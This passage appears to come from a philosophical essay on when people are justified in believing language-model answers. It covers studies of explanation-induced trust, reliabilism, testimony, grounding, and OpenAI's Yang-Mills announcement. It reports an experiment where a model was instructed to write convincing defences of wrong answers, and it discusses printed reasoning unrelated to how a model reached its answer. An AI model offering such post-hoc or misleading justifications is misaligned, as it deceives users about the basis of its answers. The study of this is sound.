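*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compares several kinds of explanation. The researchers asked 125 high-school graduates to judge whether a model's answers to questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam were correct. The questions were meant to be too hard for participants to solve, but easy enough for them to follow an explanation. Each person judged four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The researchers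 randomly assigned participants to five groups, each of which saw different material with the answers.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.11 |
| The model's reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.39 |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.29 |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.28 |
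| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.44 |

The last column, calculated from the other two, is the likelihood ratio for a reader's acceptance. It shows how strongly a participant accepting an answer supports the claim that the answer was right.

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments are persuasive but not informative, but their figures support a milder conclusion. People who saw a trace accepted far more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and no more wrong ones. They judged 60.4% of answers correctly, compared with 53.8% for the answer-only group, and did as well as people who saw arguments for and against. The one-sided argument fits the description better because it also raised acceptance of wrong answers, though by less than it raised acceptance of right ones. People who saw arguments for and against accepted the fewest wrong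 answers and had the best ratio of right to wrong answers accepted. However, each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a gap of seven points could easily be chance, and the main text reports no significance tests.

Palod and colleagues also asked participants whether the material had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments and 56.5% of the traces. The traces may or may not give the model's real reasons, but the one-sided arguments had no connection with how the model reached its answer, because a different model wrote them afterwards with instructions to explain why the answer was correct.

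These ratings also bear on whether wrong answers can look as good as right ones. Going by the published percentages, participants found one-sided arguments helpful almost equally often for right and wrong answers. The likelihood ratio was about 1.03, very close to the sceptic's case of equal rates. For traces it was about 1.2, which would raise a probability of 0.70 to 0.74. With so few participants, this difference could also be due to chance, but it makes sense that a model told to defend an answer would write equally helpful-looking defences of right and wrong ones, while working that leads to a wrong answer has at least some chance of looking wrong.

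### The epistemia thesis

In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) think the problem extends beyond particular layouts. They use "epistemia" to describe a condition in which plausible language replaces the evaluation of a claim, so that people feel they know something without having judged it. In their view, this happens even when the answers are accurate.

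Quattrociocchi and colleagues' argument is mainly conceptual. They divide human judgement into seven stages and compare each with something a model does. People start from perception, reason about causes, notice when they are unsure and can decline to judge, whereas a model starts from text and predicts likely continuations. They hold that nothing inside the model distinguishes true continuations from false ones. The model therefore does not evaluate the claim, and its finished answer makes it easy for the user to skip that evaluation too.

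The user's lack of effort cannot be the whole problem, because a patient who asks her pharmacist about azithromycin also gets an answer without working it out. The thesis also requires that the model does no evaluation, which is doubtful. Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that models "lack metacognition entirely" and cannot track their own reliability. But in one test, Steyvers and colleagues gave a model its own short answers and asked whether each was true or false. The probability it assigned to "true" separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.78.

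Quattrociocchi and colleagues could reply that this is not real self-monitoring, since the researchers had to extract the probability and the ordinary explanations conveyed little of it. They may be right, but then part of the problem is how developers present answers, which they can change. That makes it harder to argue that the architecture alone is responsible.

The paper offers no new psychological experiment. It cites older research on fluency and confidence, including a mock-trial study in which jurors found confident witnesses more credible. Experiments on model answers are broadly consistent with this research, but they mostly measured confidence and agreement, not whether people felt they had judged the answer. Someone can accept an answer knowing that she has not checked it. The closest evidence comes from Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, whose participants were less likely to want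 to ask a follow-up question when an answer came with an explanation or sources, perhaps because they felt the matter was settled. The experiment also suggests that the problem is avoidable, since sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues expect the danger to grow as models improve, because better models are more persuasive. Greater accuracy could offset this. Palod and colleagues deliberately made half of their answers wrong, and 44% of the answers that people accepted after reading a one-sided argument were mistaken. If 95% of the answers had been right and people had accepted right and wrong ones at the same rates as before, only about 4% of the accepted answers would have been mistaken. Readers would mostly be right because the model was, even though its explanations would be no better as evidence. But people who rarely see errors may stop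 looking for them, which would change the acceptance rates.

Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, accept the warning but reject the comparison behind it, because it sets a person with colleagues, instruments and institutions against a model without them. People are often reliable only because others review, repeat and correct their work. Astronomers can learn from a telescope, even though it does not perceive as an observer does, because they have procedures for controlling and contesting its results. Cabitza and Colombo therefore want to assess the whole practice in which people prompt a model, then interpret, verify and act on its output.

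This is a good objection to the idea that a model's internal workings alone determine what people can learn from it, but it does less to address the worry about someone using a model on their own. A hospital pharmacy can have a second person check every answer about drug interactions, while the patient at home with her new antibiotic may have only the three numbered lines on her screen.

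## Evidence, reliability and testimony as grounds for believing a model

The patient with three numbered lines on her screen cannot measure the enzyme herself. Epistemologists disagree about what would justify her in believing the lines anyway. Some look at what reasons she has, while others look at how often her source is right, whether or not she knows the figure. They have also long debated when it is reasonable to take someone's word for something, though that debate may not apply to programs at all.

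### Grounds for the premises

Evidentialism is the view that a belief is justified to the extent that the believer's evidence supports it. Suppose the patient got the clarithromycin answer. Her evidence for the second premise, that clarithromycin strongly inhibits CYP3A4, starts with the program's having displayed that sentence. This becomes evidence about the enzyme only once she has reason to think that such sentences from the program are usually true. She has such a reason if her pharmacist has confirmed twenty-nine of the thirty answers it has given her about her medicines. If she installed it this morning, she has little beyond its general reputation.

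Evidentialism therefore allows believing a model, but it requires grounds for every premise that carries information, and presenting a premise as a numbered line does not provide them.

Foundationalists hold that some beliefs, such as simple beliefs about what one sees or remembers, are justified without support from other beliefs, and that every other justified belief depends on these. A numbered argument has a similar structure, because its premises appear without support and its conclusion depends on them. But the premise "clarithromycin strongly inhibits CYP3A4" is not a foundational belief for anyone, and the answer leaves out the support people have for believing it. Pharmacologists believe it because they have measured drug levels in people who took clarithromycin with drugs that the enzyme breaks down. The patient, if she is justified, believes it because she sees it on the screen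 and remembers that the program has been right before.

She could ask the model to defend the premise, and it might reply with two further premises, which would also need grounds. She will keep needing grounds until she reaches something she can check without the model, such as the FDA's table of inhibitors. Her grounds are then the table, though the argument helped her find what to look up.

### When agreement is evidence

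Coherentists hold that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together, roughly as the entries in a crossword support each other, and not by resting on foundations. A long structured answer whose lines all fit might then seem to justify itself. The usual objection is that a carefully plotted novel can also fit together without being true. Coherentists can reply that widespread agreement among claims would be a strange coincidence if they were false, but whether it would be depends on how the agreement came about.

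Suppose a claim has a probability of 0.5 before anyone reports on it, and two reports then both call it true. Each report is 80% reliable, meaning that it gives the correct verdict with probability 0.8 whether the claim is true or false. Suppose also that the reports are independent: given the truth about the claim, an error in one does not make an error in the other likelier. Then

P(true | both reports) = (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.94

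If the second reporter copied the first, both are right with probability 0.8 and both are wrong with probability 0.2, so the claim has a probability of 0.8, the same as with one report. If the second reporter copies half the time and otherwise investigates, the probability is about 0.86.

Agreement between reports supports a claim only if the reports already have some credibility individually. If reports on a yes-or-no question are right only half the time, the claim's probability stays at 0.5 even when a hundred independent ones agree. A coherentist can avoid this by granting every report a little credibility at the start, but then agreement is no longer the only source of justification.

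The premises in a model's answer are much like reports copied from one another. The model generates each token based on the preceding text, so after it writes "azithromycin strongly inhibits CYP3A4", later lines will tend to agree. A later field advising the patient to pause her statin is therefore not independent evidence about the enzyme. Asking again in a new conversation removes the earlier text but uses the same parameters, so an error learned in training will probably recur. A model from another company provides a better check, though it may have learned from much of the same public text. A pharmacist who hasn't consulted the same model is better still.

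Sources that look independent may not be. If the model used a search tool and based its answer on the NHS guidance, the answer and the guidance count as one report, and the patient would lose nothing by reading only the guidance.

Disagreement between a model's answers is easier to interpret than agreement. If the same model classifies azithromycin as a strong inhibitor in one conversation and as a non-inhibitor in the next, at least one answer is wrong. With two equally reliable reports, one for the claim and one against, the probability returns to its starting value of 0.5. Repeating a question can therefore expose an unreliable answer with little effort, but repeated agreement from one model confirms much less than it seems to.

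Premises that share errors corroborate each other poorly, but their risks of error also compound less. If the five premises at 0.95 from the earlier table come from one source and are either all true or all false, the probability that all five are true is 0.95, rather than the 0.77 it would be if they were independent. However, a reader rarely knows how strongly a model's errors are correlated.

### Reliability without reasons

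*What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), by Alvin Goldman, is the classic statement of reliabilism, the view that justified beliefs come from processes that usually produce true ones. Goldman treats inference separately because good reasoning from false beliefs can produce more false beliefs. For an inferred belief to be justified, the inference must be conditionally reliable, meaning that it usually yields true conclusions from true premises, and the beliefs it starts from must themselves be justified. Valid inference meets the first requirement because it always yields true conclusions from true premises. The patient therefore reasons correctly from the azithromycin premises to their conclusion, and whether her belief in the conclusion is justified depends on how she came to believe the premises.

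If someone forms her beliefs about drug interactions by accepting the output of a program that is right 97% of the time, a simple reliabilist will count those beliefs as justified, even if she has never checked an answer and cannot say why she trusts the program. Many philosophers find this too generous. Laurence BonJour describes a man named Norman who is reliably clairvoyant but has no reason to think so. One day Norman comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour thinks this belief is irrational, even though the power that produced it is reliable. Someone who accepts everything from the first chatbot she opens may be in Norman's position if the chatbot happens to be good.

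Reliabilism has another difficulty, known as the generality problem, which Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed in a 1998 paper. Every belief results from a process that belongs to many types at once, and the types may differ in reliability. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone has checked 1,000 of a model's answers:

| Type of question | Answers checked | Right | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
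| Any question | 1,000 | 951 | 95% |
| Arithmetic | 900 | 891 | 99% |
| Drug interactions | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Interactions between azithromycin's family of antibiotics and statins | 5 | 4 | 80% |

The patient's belief results both from "accepting this model's answers", which is 95% reliable, and from "accepting this model's answers about drug interactions", which is 60% reliable. The narrowest process type, "accepting this answer about azithromycin today", covers only one case, so it is either 100% or 0% reliable. If the reliability of that type determined whether a belief was justified, every true belief would be justified and every false one unjustified. But a justified belief can be false, as with the patient whose pharmacist misread the label.

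Some reliabilists reply that context determines which type matters. In practice, a reader can use the narrowest type with enough checked cases. Here that is drug interactions, at 60%, because five answers about one family of antibiotics are too few to rely on. This advice is sensible but does not solve the theoretical problem. It also requires the reader to collect and weigh evidence about the model, which reliabilism was supposed to make unnecessary.

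An answer's format can also matter when deciding which type of process to assess for reliability. Fan's long schema sharply lowered one model's score on hard mathematics, so someone who had learned to trust that model from its free-text answers would not be justified in trusting its schema-formatted answers as much.

In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek adapted reliabilism to computer simulations, where a calculation may have far too many steps for anyone to follow. They argue, in a view called computational reliabilism, that a scientist can still be justified in believing the results because the simulation is a reliable process. They list four sources of evidence for its reliability: tests of whether the program solves its equations correctly and its results match measurements, checks of whether the results survive changes in the assumptions, any history of successes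 and failures, and the expert knowledge used to build the program.

Most of the grounds for trusting a computer simulation also apply to language models. Developers can compare answers with known facts, users can vary the question, and some models have long histories of use. But developers can check a weather simulation's program against equations, while a language model has no equations for drug interactions. A weather simulation also does only one task, so its past forecasts are evidence about its next one. A general-purpose model may answer questions about algebra and antibiotics in the same conversation, which raises the generality problem of deciding which past answers count as evidence of its reliability on a given question.

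### What reliability leaves out

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, accepts that models can approximate reliabilist justification but argues that they lack reflective justification, which requires a person to understand the basis on which she counts a claim as true. In his view, models reliably pass on information that people have already justified. He worries that if correct answers are easy to get, people will have less reason to understand anything, and their own beliefs will become less well justified.

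Someone who lacks a reflective basis for a claim can still meet Hila's standard by consistently evaluating the reliability of her sources. The patient can do that without studying pharmacology. She falls short only if she accepts the answer without considering where it came from, and a neat layout could do harm by making that step seem unnecessary.

The view that models transmit existing justification fits the drug examples, since pharmacologists had measured the effect of clarithromycin before any model wrote about it. It fits new mathematics badly, because when a model produces a proof of something nobody had proved, there is no earlier justification to pass on. Either the proof itself justifies belief in the result, or that belief has to depend on something else, such as a record of earlier proofs that held up.

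### Testing a recommendation when nobody knows the right answer

All these accounts assume that someone could in principle count right and wrong answers, but many questions people ask models have no agreed answer. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose a test for such cases. They define a recommendation's warrant as the range of circumstances over which it has support, and they estimate it by changing the question and seeing whether the model changes its choice between two options.

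The procedure has four tests, T0 to T3. Another model writes the altered questions for T1 to T3, and the model under test answers each version several times. The example in the table is invented.

| Test | What changes | Example: "Should a small bakery lease or buy a delivery van?" | Category if the choice changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Nothing | The same question, repeated | No Warrant |
| T1 | The wording, but not the decision | "Buy or lease", in the opposite order | No Warrant |
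| T2 | The question becomes more specific | The bakery delivers only on Saturdays | Conditional Warrant |
| T3 | The question becomes broader, or moves to a related case | Any small shop, or a florist | Basic Warrant |

The first test a recommendation fails determines its category, and a recommendation that passes all four has Strong Warrant. The middle categories are useful in practice. For example, if the recommendation changes from "lease" to "buy" for Saturday deliveries, the baker has learned which detail to include in her question.

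Vardi and Sedoc tested the procedure on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Llama family, using 100 questions on 22 topics and another 40 whose proper category experts had set or confirmed in advance. People who classified a sample of 24 altered questions agreed with the intended test in 23 cases. For all six models tested on the 40 expert-rated questions, the average category never fell as the experts' rating rose, and the upward trend was statistically significant for five. On the other questions, people also tended to agree with each other more about recommendations with stronger warrant. This held for all seven models in the comparison and was significant for six. The categories also provided information that the models' stated confidence did not.

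This is good evidence that the tests measure how widely a recommendation holds up, but weaker evidence that the recommendation is right. A model that chose the wrong option in every version of a question would receive Strong Warrant, and Vardi and Sedoc explicitly distinguish warrant from correctness. The link with human consensus does not establish correctness either, because models learn from human writing. A popular mistake could make people agree with each other and also make the model's recommendation stable, just as an error in one report is repeated in its copies.

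### Taking a model's word for it

People learn most of what they know about medicines by being told. *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios producidos por IA* (Álvarez and Espinosa, 2024) sets out the main theories of how this can justify belief. Reductionists, following Hume, say that a hearer needs reasons other than testimony to think the speaker reliable, such as her own past experience, and must have no evidence that the claim is false. Non-reductionists, following Reid, treat being told something as a source of justification in its own right. On this view, a traveller who asks a stranger for directions may believe the answer without knowing how accurate the stranger has been in the past, provided nothing seems wrong.

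The reductionist wants to see the model's track record, as the evidentialist does, so it hardly matters to her whether we call the output testimony. But if non-reductionism applied to models, the patient could believe the first fluent answer she ever read, as long as she had no defeater. The non-reductionist therefore needs to say whether a model is the kind of speaker that can be believed without a track record.

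One objection to treating a language model's output as testimony is that the model cannot be responsible for its truth. *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman, 2024) identifies three requirements in the standard theories: a testifier must intend to testify, must be open to assessment as a rational and responsible agent, and must be someone others can trust rather than merely rely on. Elizabeth Fricker, for example, holds that a person who tells others something is responsible for its truth. Sanford Goldberg observes that when a computer gives false information, we blame the programmer or our own use of the program, not the computer. According to Annette Baier, a person can betray those who trust her, but a machine can only disappoint them.

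These demands matter because part of the reason to presume that a stranger is honest is that people have something to lose by lying. Álvarez and Espinosa stress this point, drawing on Paul Faulkner's account of trust, in which a hearer expects a speaker to be honest partly because the hearer is depending on the speaker. On the "assurance view", the speaker's guarantee gives the hearer her reason to believe. If the model has made no guarantee and has no reputation to protect, the reader cannot presume on these grounds that it is honest.

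Álvarez and Espinosa add an argument from Bernard Williams (1973), who held that a machine cannot be insincere because if its output does not match its internal state, it has broken down. This argument is less convincing now. In an experiment by Palod and colleagues, researchers instructed a model to argue that wrong answers were right, and it did so while working as intended. Williams could still deny that the model was insincere, since insincerity requires a speaker who believes otherwise. But a reader still cannot infer from a model working properly that its output is meant to be true.

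Fricker's own example suggests that a reader could be justified in believing what a model writes. She calls recorded train announcements "fake testimony", yet accepts that a traveller who discovers that a machine is speaking can still have a good basis for believing the announcement. But the comparison with models is limited, because railway staff normally vouch for the timetable that the machine reads out, whereas no pharmacologist approved the line about azithromycin before it reached the patient.

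In *Learning from Words* (2008), Jennifer Lackey describes a teacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds but teaches it accurately because she considers it her duty. Her pupils can learn from her that humans evolved, although she does not believe it. Lackey concludes that the reliability of what a speaker says matters, rather than what the speaker believes. If she is right, a model's lack of beliefs does not in itself prevent people from learning from its outputs, leaving aside whether its words are about anything. She also thinks that hearers need some positive reason to accept what they hear.

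Lackey nevertheless restricts testimony to persons, which Freiman cites as one of his main examples of how philosophers have built their theories around human beings. Cummins (2026), in the student paper *Can Machines Testify?*, argues that the restriction reflects intuition rather than anything testimony requires. Freiman proposes a new category, "AI-testimony". An output belongs to it if it makes a claim, if no other human was directly involved in generating and delivering it, and if people experience it as similar to something a human would say.

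The last condition may exclude structured outputs. A conversational paragraph about azithromycin would count as AI-testimony, but the same claim in a JSON file might not, because JSON does not resemble ordinary speech. The patient has the same reasons to believe the claim in both cases. So the category may describe well how people react to talking machines, but it does not settle whether she should believe them.

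Álvarez and Espinosa mention a child who saw 17 doctors about chronic pain and got an accurate diagnosis only after his mother entered his medical records into ChatGPT. Even a fairly unreliable answer could justify asking a doctor to test for one more condition, whether or not it counted as testimony, because a test costs little and the existing explanations had failed. Believing the diagnosis before anyone had tested for it would have required much stronger grounds.

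### A right answer with an idle argument

The reader of the misprinted reference book had a justified true belief, but only by luck. Structured outputs seem to invite this kind of luck, because a model might arrive at a right answer in one way and then print an argument that had no part in it. Suppose someone asks whether 221 is a prime number, and a model answers:

1. 221 is divisible by 3.
2. No number greater than 3 that is divisible by 3 is prime.
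3. Therefore 221 is not prime.

The argument is valid, and its conclusion is true because 221 is 13 times 17, but its first line is false. Suppose also that the model almost never misclassifies numbers this small and would have given the same answer without these lines.

One reader has good reason to trust the model, accepts both premises and infers the conclusion. Her belief is true and justified but depends on a false premise, as in Gettier's original cases. Another skips to the last line and believes it because he knows the model is accurate about small numbers. His belief has a better claim to be knowledge, because it does not depend on the false premise and is what Sosa and Williamson call safe, meaning that it could not easily have been false.

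A careful reader does better than both. She adds the digits of 221, gets 5, and concludes that it is not divisible by 3. She can no longer rely on the printed argument, and may start to doubt the model, but she can try other divisors until she finds that 13 divides 221.

Suppose that line 1 had said "221 is divisible by 13", with line 2 changed to match, and that these lines again played no part in producing the answer. A reader who does the division and gets 17 knows that 221 is not prime, however the model reached its answer. She would know this just as well if she had found the calculation on a scrap of paper. The Gettier worry returns if she skips the division and reasons that the model must be right because it worked the answer out by dividing. Her belief then rests on a false premise about how the model got its answer, even though everything on the screen is true.

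If a model's printed argument played no part in producing its answer, that can undermine the belief of readers who treat the argument as evidence of how the model works. For these readers, the accuracy of that evidence matters as much as the accuracy of the answer. It does not undermine the belief of someone who checks the argument or relies only on the model's record of right answers.

### A laboratory's word

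On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced, without giving readers anything to check, that an unreleased model had proved the existence of certain quantum field theories, including pure Yang-Mills theory. Physicists use Yang-Mills theory to describe three of the four known fundamental forces. "Existence" means that the theory has a rigorous mathematical foundation. Proving it for pure Yang-Mills theory is one part of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. The proof does not address the other part, the "mass gap", which involves showing that the theory predicts no massless particles.

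OpenAI released its models' output for two of the three results it announced that day. It left the release of the third, a 1,147-page Yang-Mills proof, to five physicists: David Gross, Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, the physicists wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it. The mathematician Peter Woit quotes the announcement in *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026). OpenAI says its models wrote the proof in ordinary mathematical language by 9 September, and that the company finished translating it into Lean on 16 October.

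The Lean proof may have been excellent, but on 26 October its structure could not help a member of the public, who could see neither the proof nor the code. Her only ground for belief was OpenAI's word that they existed. This was ordinary testimony, and a company meets the usual demands on testimony better than a model does, because its staff can intend to inform people, and others can hold the company responsible if the staff mislead them. But OpenAI also had an interest in being believed. Woit, a harsh critic of the announcement, points to the company's effort to justify a valuation of more than a trillion dollars.

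OpenAI's record offered some support. In September it had released a solution to another Millennium problem, on the Navier-Stokes equations, with a Lean proof attached. But a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not match the accompanying paper, although Hansen thought the code reflected a solution. The generality problem also applies to laboratories. Results that OpenAI announces with a public Lean proof are a different type from those it announces but withholds, so a good record in one is limited evidence about the other.

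Press coverage could make the claim look better supported than it was. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI announces three ‘major’ scientific discoveries in math, computer science and physics*, Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* and Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* all reported the physics result and attributed it to the same announcement. Because they repeated a single source, reading all three gave hardly more reason to believe the result than reading one. All three did make clear that the physics material was not yet public.

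Famous names could mislead in a similar way, because experts who agree to examine a proof have not yet vouched for it. Enter.co reports that three computer scientists reviewing one of the other results warned that their participation should not count as certification.

Woit reports that the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, whose members are unpaid and independent of AI companies, called for the immediate release of the Yang-Mills material. According to Enter.co, a panel of mathematical advisers had recommended the day before the announcement that companies not choose reviewers in advance, because this gives some people access before others. Restricting access also limits the grounds for belief, because everyone except the five people who have the proof must take somebody's word for it.

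According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicists reported on 10 November that they had checked that the Lean version corresponded to the problem. They published its roughly one million lines of code but held back the 1,147 pages, which they said they did "not claim to fully understand". Outsiders could now examine the code themselves instead of having to take OpenAI's word that it existed.

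In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* (2026), Woit objects that OpenAI has proved only "weak existence", which the official description of the prize problem explicitly excludes unless other techniques also establish further properties of the theory. Jaffe and Edward Witten wrote that description. Jaffe was one of the five physicists who declared themselves satisfied, and Mint reported that Witten called the proof a "very important milestone". Woit's objection, if correct, defeats the claim that OpenAI has solved part of the prize problem, but it gives no reason to doubt that the Lean proof establishes the theorem it states.

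Later in November, after about a month of secrecy, the physicists released the 1,147 pages and further assessments. Woit's *The Shepherds Release the Flock* (2026) describes the assessments of pure Yang-Mills theory as mostly checks that the Lean version agrees with the claims in ordinary language. He calls the assessments of the other theories highly incomplete. OpenAI described one of those theories as a completion of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particle physics. Woit disputes this because the construction has no Higgs field, which gives many particles their mass in the Standard Model.

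By the end of November, the claims in the announcement had very different support. Public code and the judgement of five physicists supported the claim about pure Yang-Mills theory, though there was a dispute about whether the result meets the requirements of the prize problem. The assessment of the claim to have completed the Standard Model was unfinished, and that claim faced a specific objection. Someone who believed both claims on 26 October was relying on the company's word for each and could not have known which would later have better support.

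## What would make a model's statements about the world

Nobody doubts that OpenAI's announcement was about quantum field theory, whether or not it was true, because people wrote it. The patient's answer came from a program that has never handled an antibiotic or measured an enzyme. Some philosophers and linguists conclude that such a program's words are not about antibiotics, enzymes or anything else. If so, the patient has only marks that look like a claim. Their worry leads to this argument:

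1. A statement can justify belief in its content only if it has content.
2. A statement has content only if its words have some connection to the things they are about.
3. The words of a model trained on text lack that connection.
4. Therefore a model's statements justify nothing.

The connection in line 2 is usually called grounding. Line 4 is stronger than the premises allow. They show at most that a model's statement cannot justify belief in its content, because it has no content, but the statement might still be evidence for something.

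### Evidence without content

Things without content are often evidence. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) uses the standard example of smoke, which carries information about fire because fire causes it, but does not represent fire. Someone who sees smoke coming through a roof is justified in believing the house is on fire.

A thermometer's reading has content because its makers marked the scale. People learn the temperature from the reading even though it means nothing to the thermometer.

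The patient can treat her program in the same way. Even if "clarithromycin strongly inhibits CYP3A4" means nothing to the model, she knows what claim English speakers make with those words. A record of right answers, like the one her pharmacist confirmed, then gives her a reason to believe the claim. The reply does not help a reader who wants to believe the claim simply because the program told her so, since the program has not told her anything if its output has no content.

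Grounding could also matter indirectly. If a program had no connection with drugs, its accuracy about them would be a coincidence, and a reader who learned this would have reason to expect the accuracy to end. But models do have some connection with drugs. They are often right about them because pharmacologists measured drug levels and published the results, and developers trained the models on text that contains those results. The dispute over line 3 is about whether this is the right kind of connection to give the model's words content.

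### Why formal notation does not help

Symbolic logic might seem to avoid the problem because its symbols have exact meanings. But only the logical symbols do, such as ∀ ("for every") and → ("if … then"). In the formula S(a), the name "a" and the predicate "S" have no meaning until someone provides an interpretation, which consists of:

- a domain, meaning a non-empty collection of objects for the formulas to be about;
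- an object in the domain for each name;
- a set of objects for each predicate, or a set of pairs if the predicate relates two things.

The formula S(a) is true under an interpretation if the object that "a" names belongs to the set for "S", and false otherwise. Here are two interpretations that differ only in what "a" names:

| | First interpretation | Second interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | Antibiotics | Antibiotics |
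| a | Clarithromycin | Azithromycin |
| S | The drugs that strongly inhibit CYP3A4 | The drugs that strongly inhibit CYP3A4 |
| S(a) | True | False |

The patient's argument, in symbols, is "∀x (S(x) → R(x)); S(a); therefore R(a)". It is valid because no interpretation makes both premises true and the conclusion false. A program can therefore check its validity without any information about what the symbols stand for, so the check cannot show whether "a" is clarithromycin or azithromycin.

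A model would probably choose more readable symbols, such as `strongly_inhibits(azithromycin, cyp3a4)`. The English words help a human reader, but in the logic they are arbitrary labels. Replacing the formula with `p7(c1, c2)` and renaming the symbols the same way everywhere else would leave every valid step valid. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad defines a symbol system partly by this property. Its rules operate only on the shapes of the symbols, although people can interpret the whole system as being about something. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) likewise counts formal logic among the representations that need grounding.

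Adding formulas narrows the possible interpretations but never leaves only one. Suppose the model adds ¬S(b), meaning that b is not S, and uses "b" for azithromycin. Both formulas are then true of the two drugs, but they are also true if "a" is the Thames, "b" is the Severn and "S" is the set of rivers that flow through London. In general, consistently replacing every object in an interpretation with a different one leaves every formula's truth value unchanged. Something besides the formulas must therefore determine that they are about drugs. In a model's output, that is usually the ordinary language around them, so there is no more reason to think the formal text has content than to think the English does.

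### The dictionary and the octopus

Harnad imagines trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. An adult who speaks another language might just manage it by using what she knows about language and the world, as cryptologists have done to decipher ancient scripts. Someone with no first language would keep going from one meaningless string to another.

Harnad's proposed solution starts from the senses. A system first forms "iconic" representations, which are internal copies of the patterns that objects produce on its sensors. From these it learns "categorical" representations, which keep only the features that distinguish, say, horses from anything a viewer might confuse with them. The word "horse" then names that category. Once some words are connected to the senses in this way, they can be used to define others, so a person who can recognise horses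 and stripes can learn from a sentence what a zebra is. Harnad was writing about programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and he thought neural networks were good candidates for learning the features.

A language model trained only on text gets no sensory input from which to learn what a horse looks like. Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that such a model cannot learn meaning, which they define as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents speakers use them to convey. Those intents concern things outside language, such as an open window or a bank balance. In their view, someone who has only the expressions has too little information to work out the intents behind them.

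Bender and Koller's example is a highly intelligent octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable, which the octopus taps. It has never seen the islands, but it becomes very good at predicting B's replies, and one day it cuts the cable and answers A itself. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for B's thoughts, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that in similar exchanges. Then a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller think the octopus must fail here, because it cannot connect "bear" or "stick" with anything. They say its earlier messages had no meaning of their own either, and that A supplied the meaning.

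They tried the bear question on GPT-2, a model from 2019, which responded "You're not going to get away with this!" In 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière observed that models often gave plausible answers to such requests, and they revised the story so that the castaways might never notice the switch. Their revision separates two claims. The first is that a system trained on text will eventually be exposed by a bad answer. People can test this claim, and it now looks wrong for requests like the one about the catapult. The second is that the system's words are meaningless however well it answers. No performance could refute this claim, but it also gives the castaway no reason to expect bad advice.

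### Reference inherited from other speakers

The octopus argument assumes that the system receives bare forms. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reject this assumption because the words in training text have a history. In their example, ants crossing sand happen to leave a trail that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete," and Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence. The ants' pattern is not about anyone, but Luke's message is about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and it is false because Kurt Gödel proved the theorem.

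Suppose Luke had never heard of Peano until he read a one-line article containing the same mistake, so that his only substantial belief about Peano is wrong. If a name referred to whoever fitted the speaker's beliefs, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel and his message would be true. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that his word refers to Peano because he picked it up from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed this approach, which is called externalism because it holds that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head.

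Putnam also described speakers who cannot tell elms from beeches. Their words still refer to the right trees, partly because they defer to people who can tell them apart. The patient is in the same position with azithromycin. She could not distinguish it from clarithromycin in a laboratory, and she may not have heard of CYP3A4 until she read the answer. If that kind of ignorance stopped words from referring, her question would be as meaningless as the model's reply.

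Whether a model inherits reference as Luke does depends on whether it belongs to the community of speakers. Mandelkern and Linzen take its ordinary-looking conversation as some evidence that it does, though they don't claim to have proved it. To the objection that members must draw the usual inferences, such as from "this is an elm" to "this is a tree", they reply that a model can learn those from text. They also argue that Luke himself would not qualify if membership required an intention to refer to whatever fits one's beliefs.

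Mandelkern and Linzen report that Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2021) also think externalism can show that models' words refer, but hold that the standard versions are modelled too closely on human beings and need revising first. Patrick Butlin (2021) accepts this conclusion for chatbots but not for language models in general. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, explore the view that a model's text, like a library's books, gets its meaning from the people who wrote the originals. They raise the difficulty that a model can introduce a new name for a new thing, and that name has no earlier use from which to derive its reference.

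Structured outputs often introduce new names ("let N be the number of patients"). Many of these cases seem manageable, because the new name can get its reference from the description, whose words already have a history.

### Meaning from relations between words

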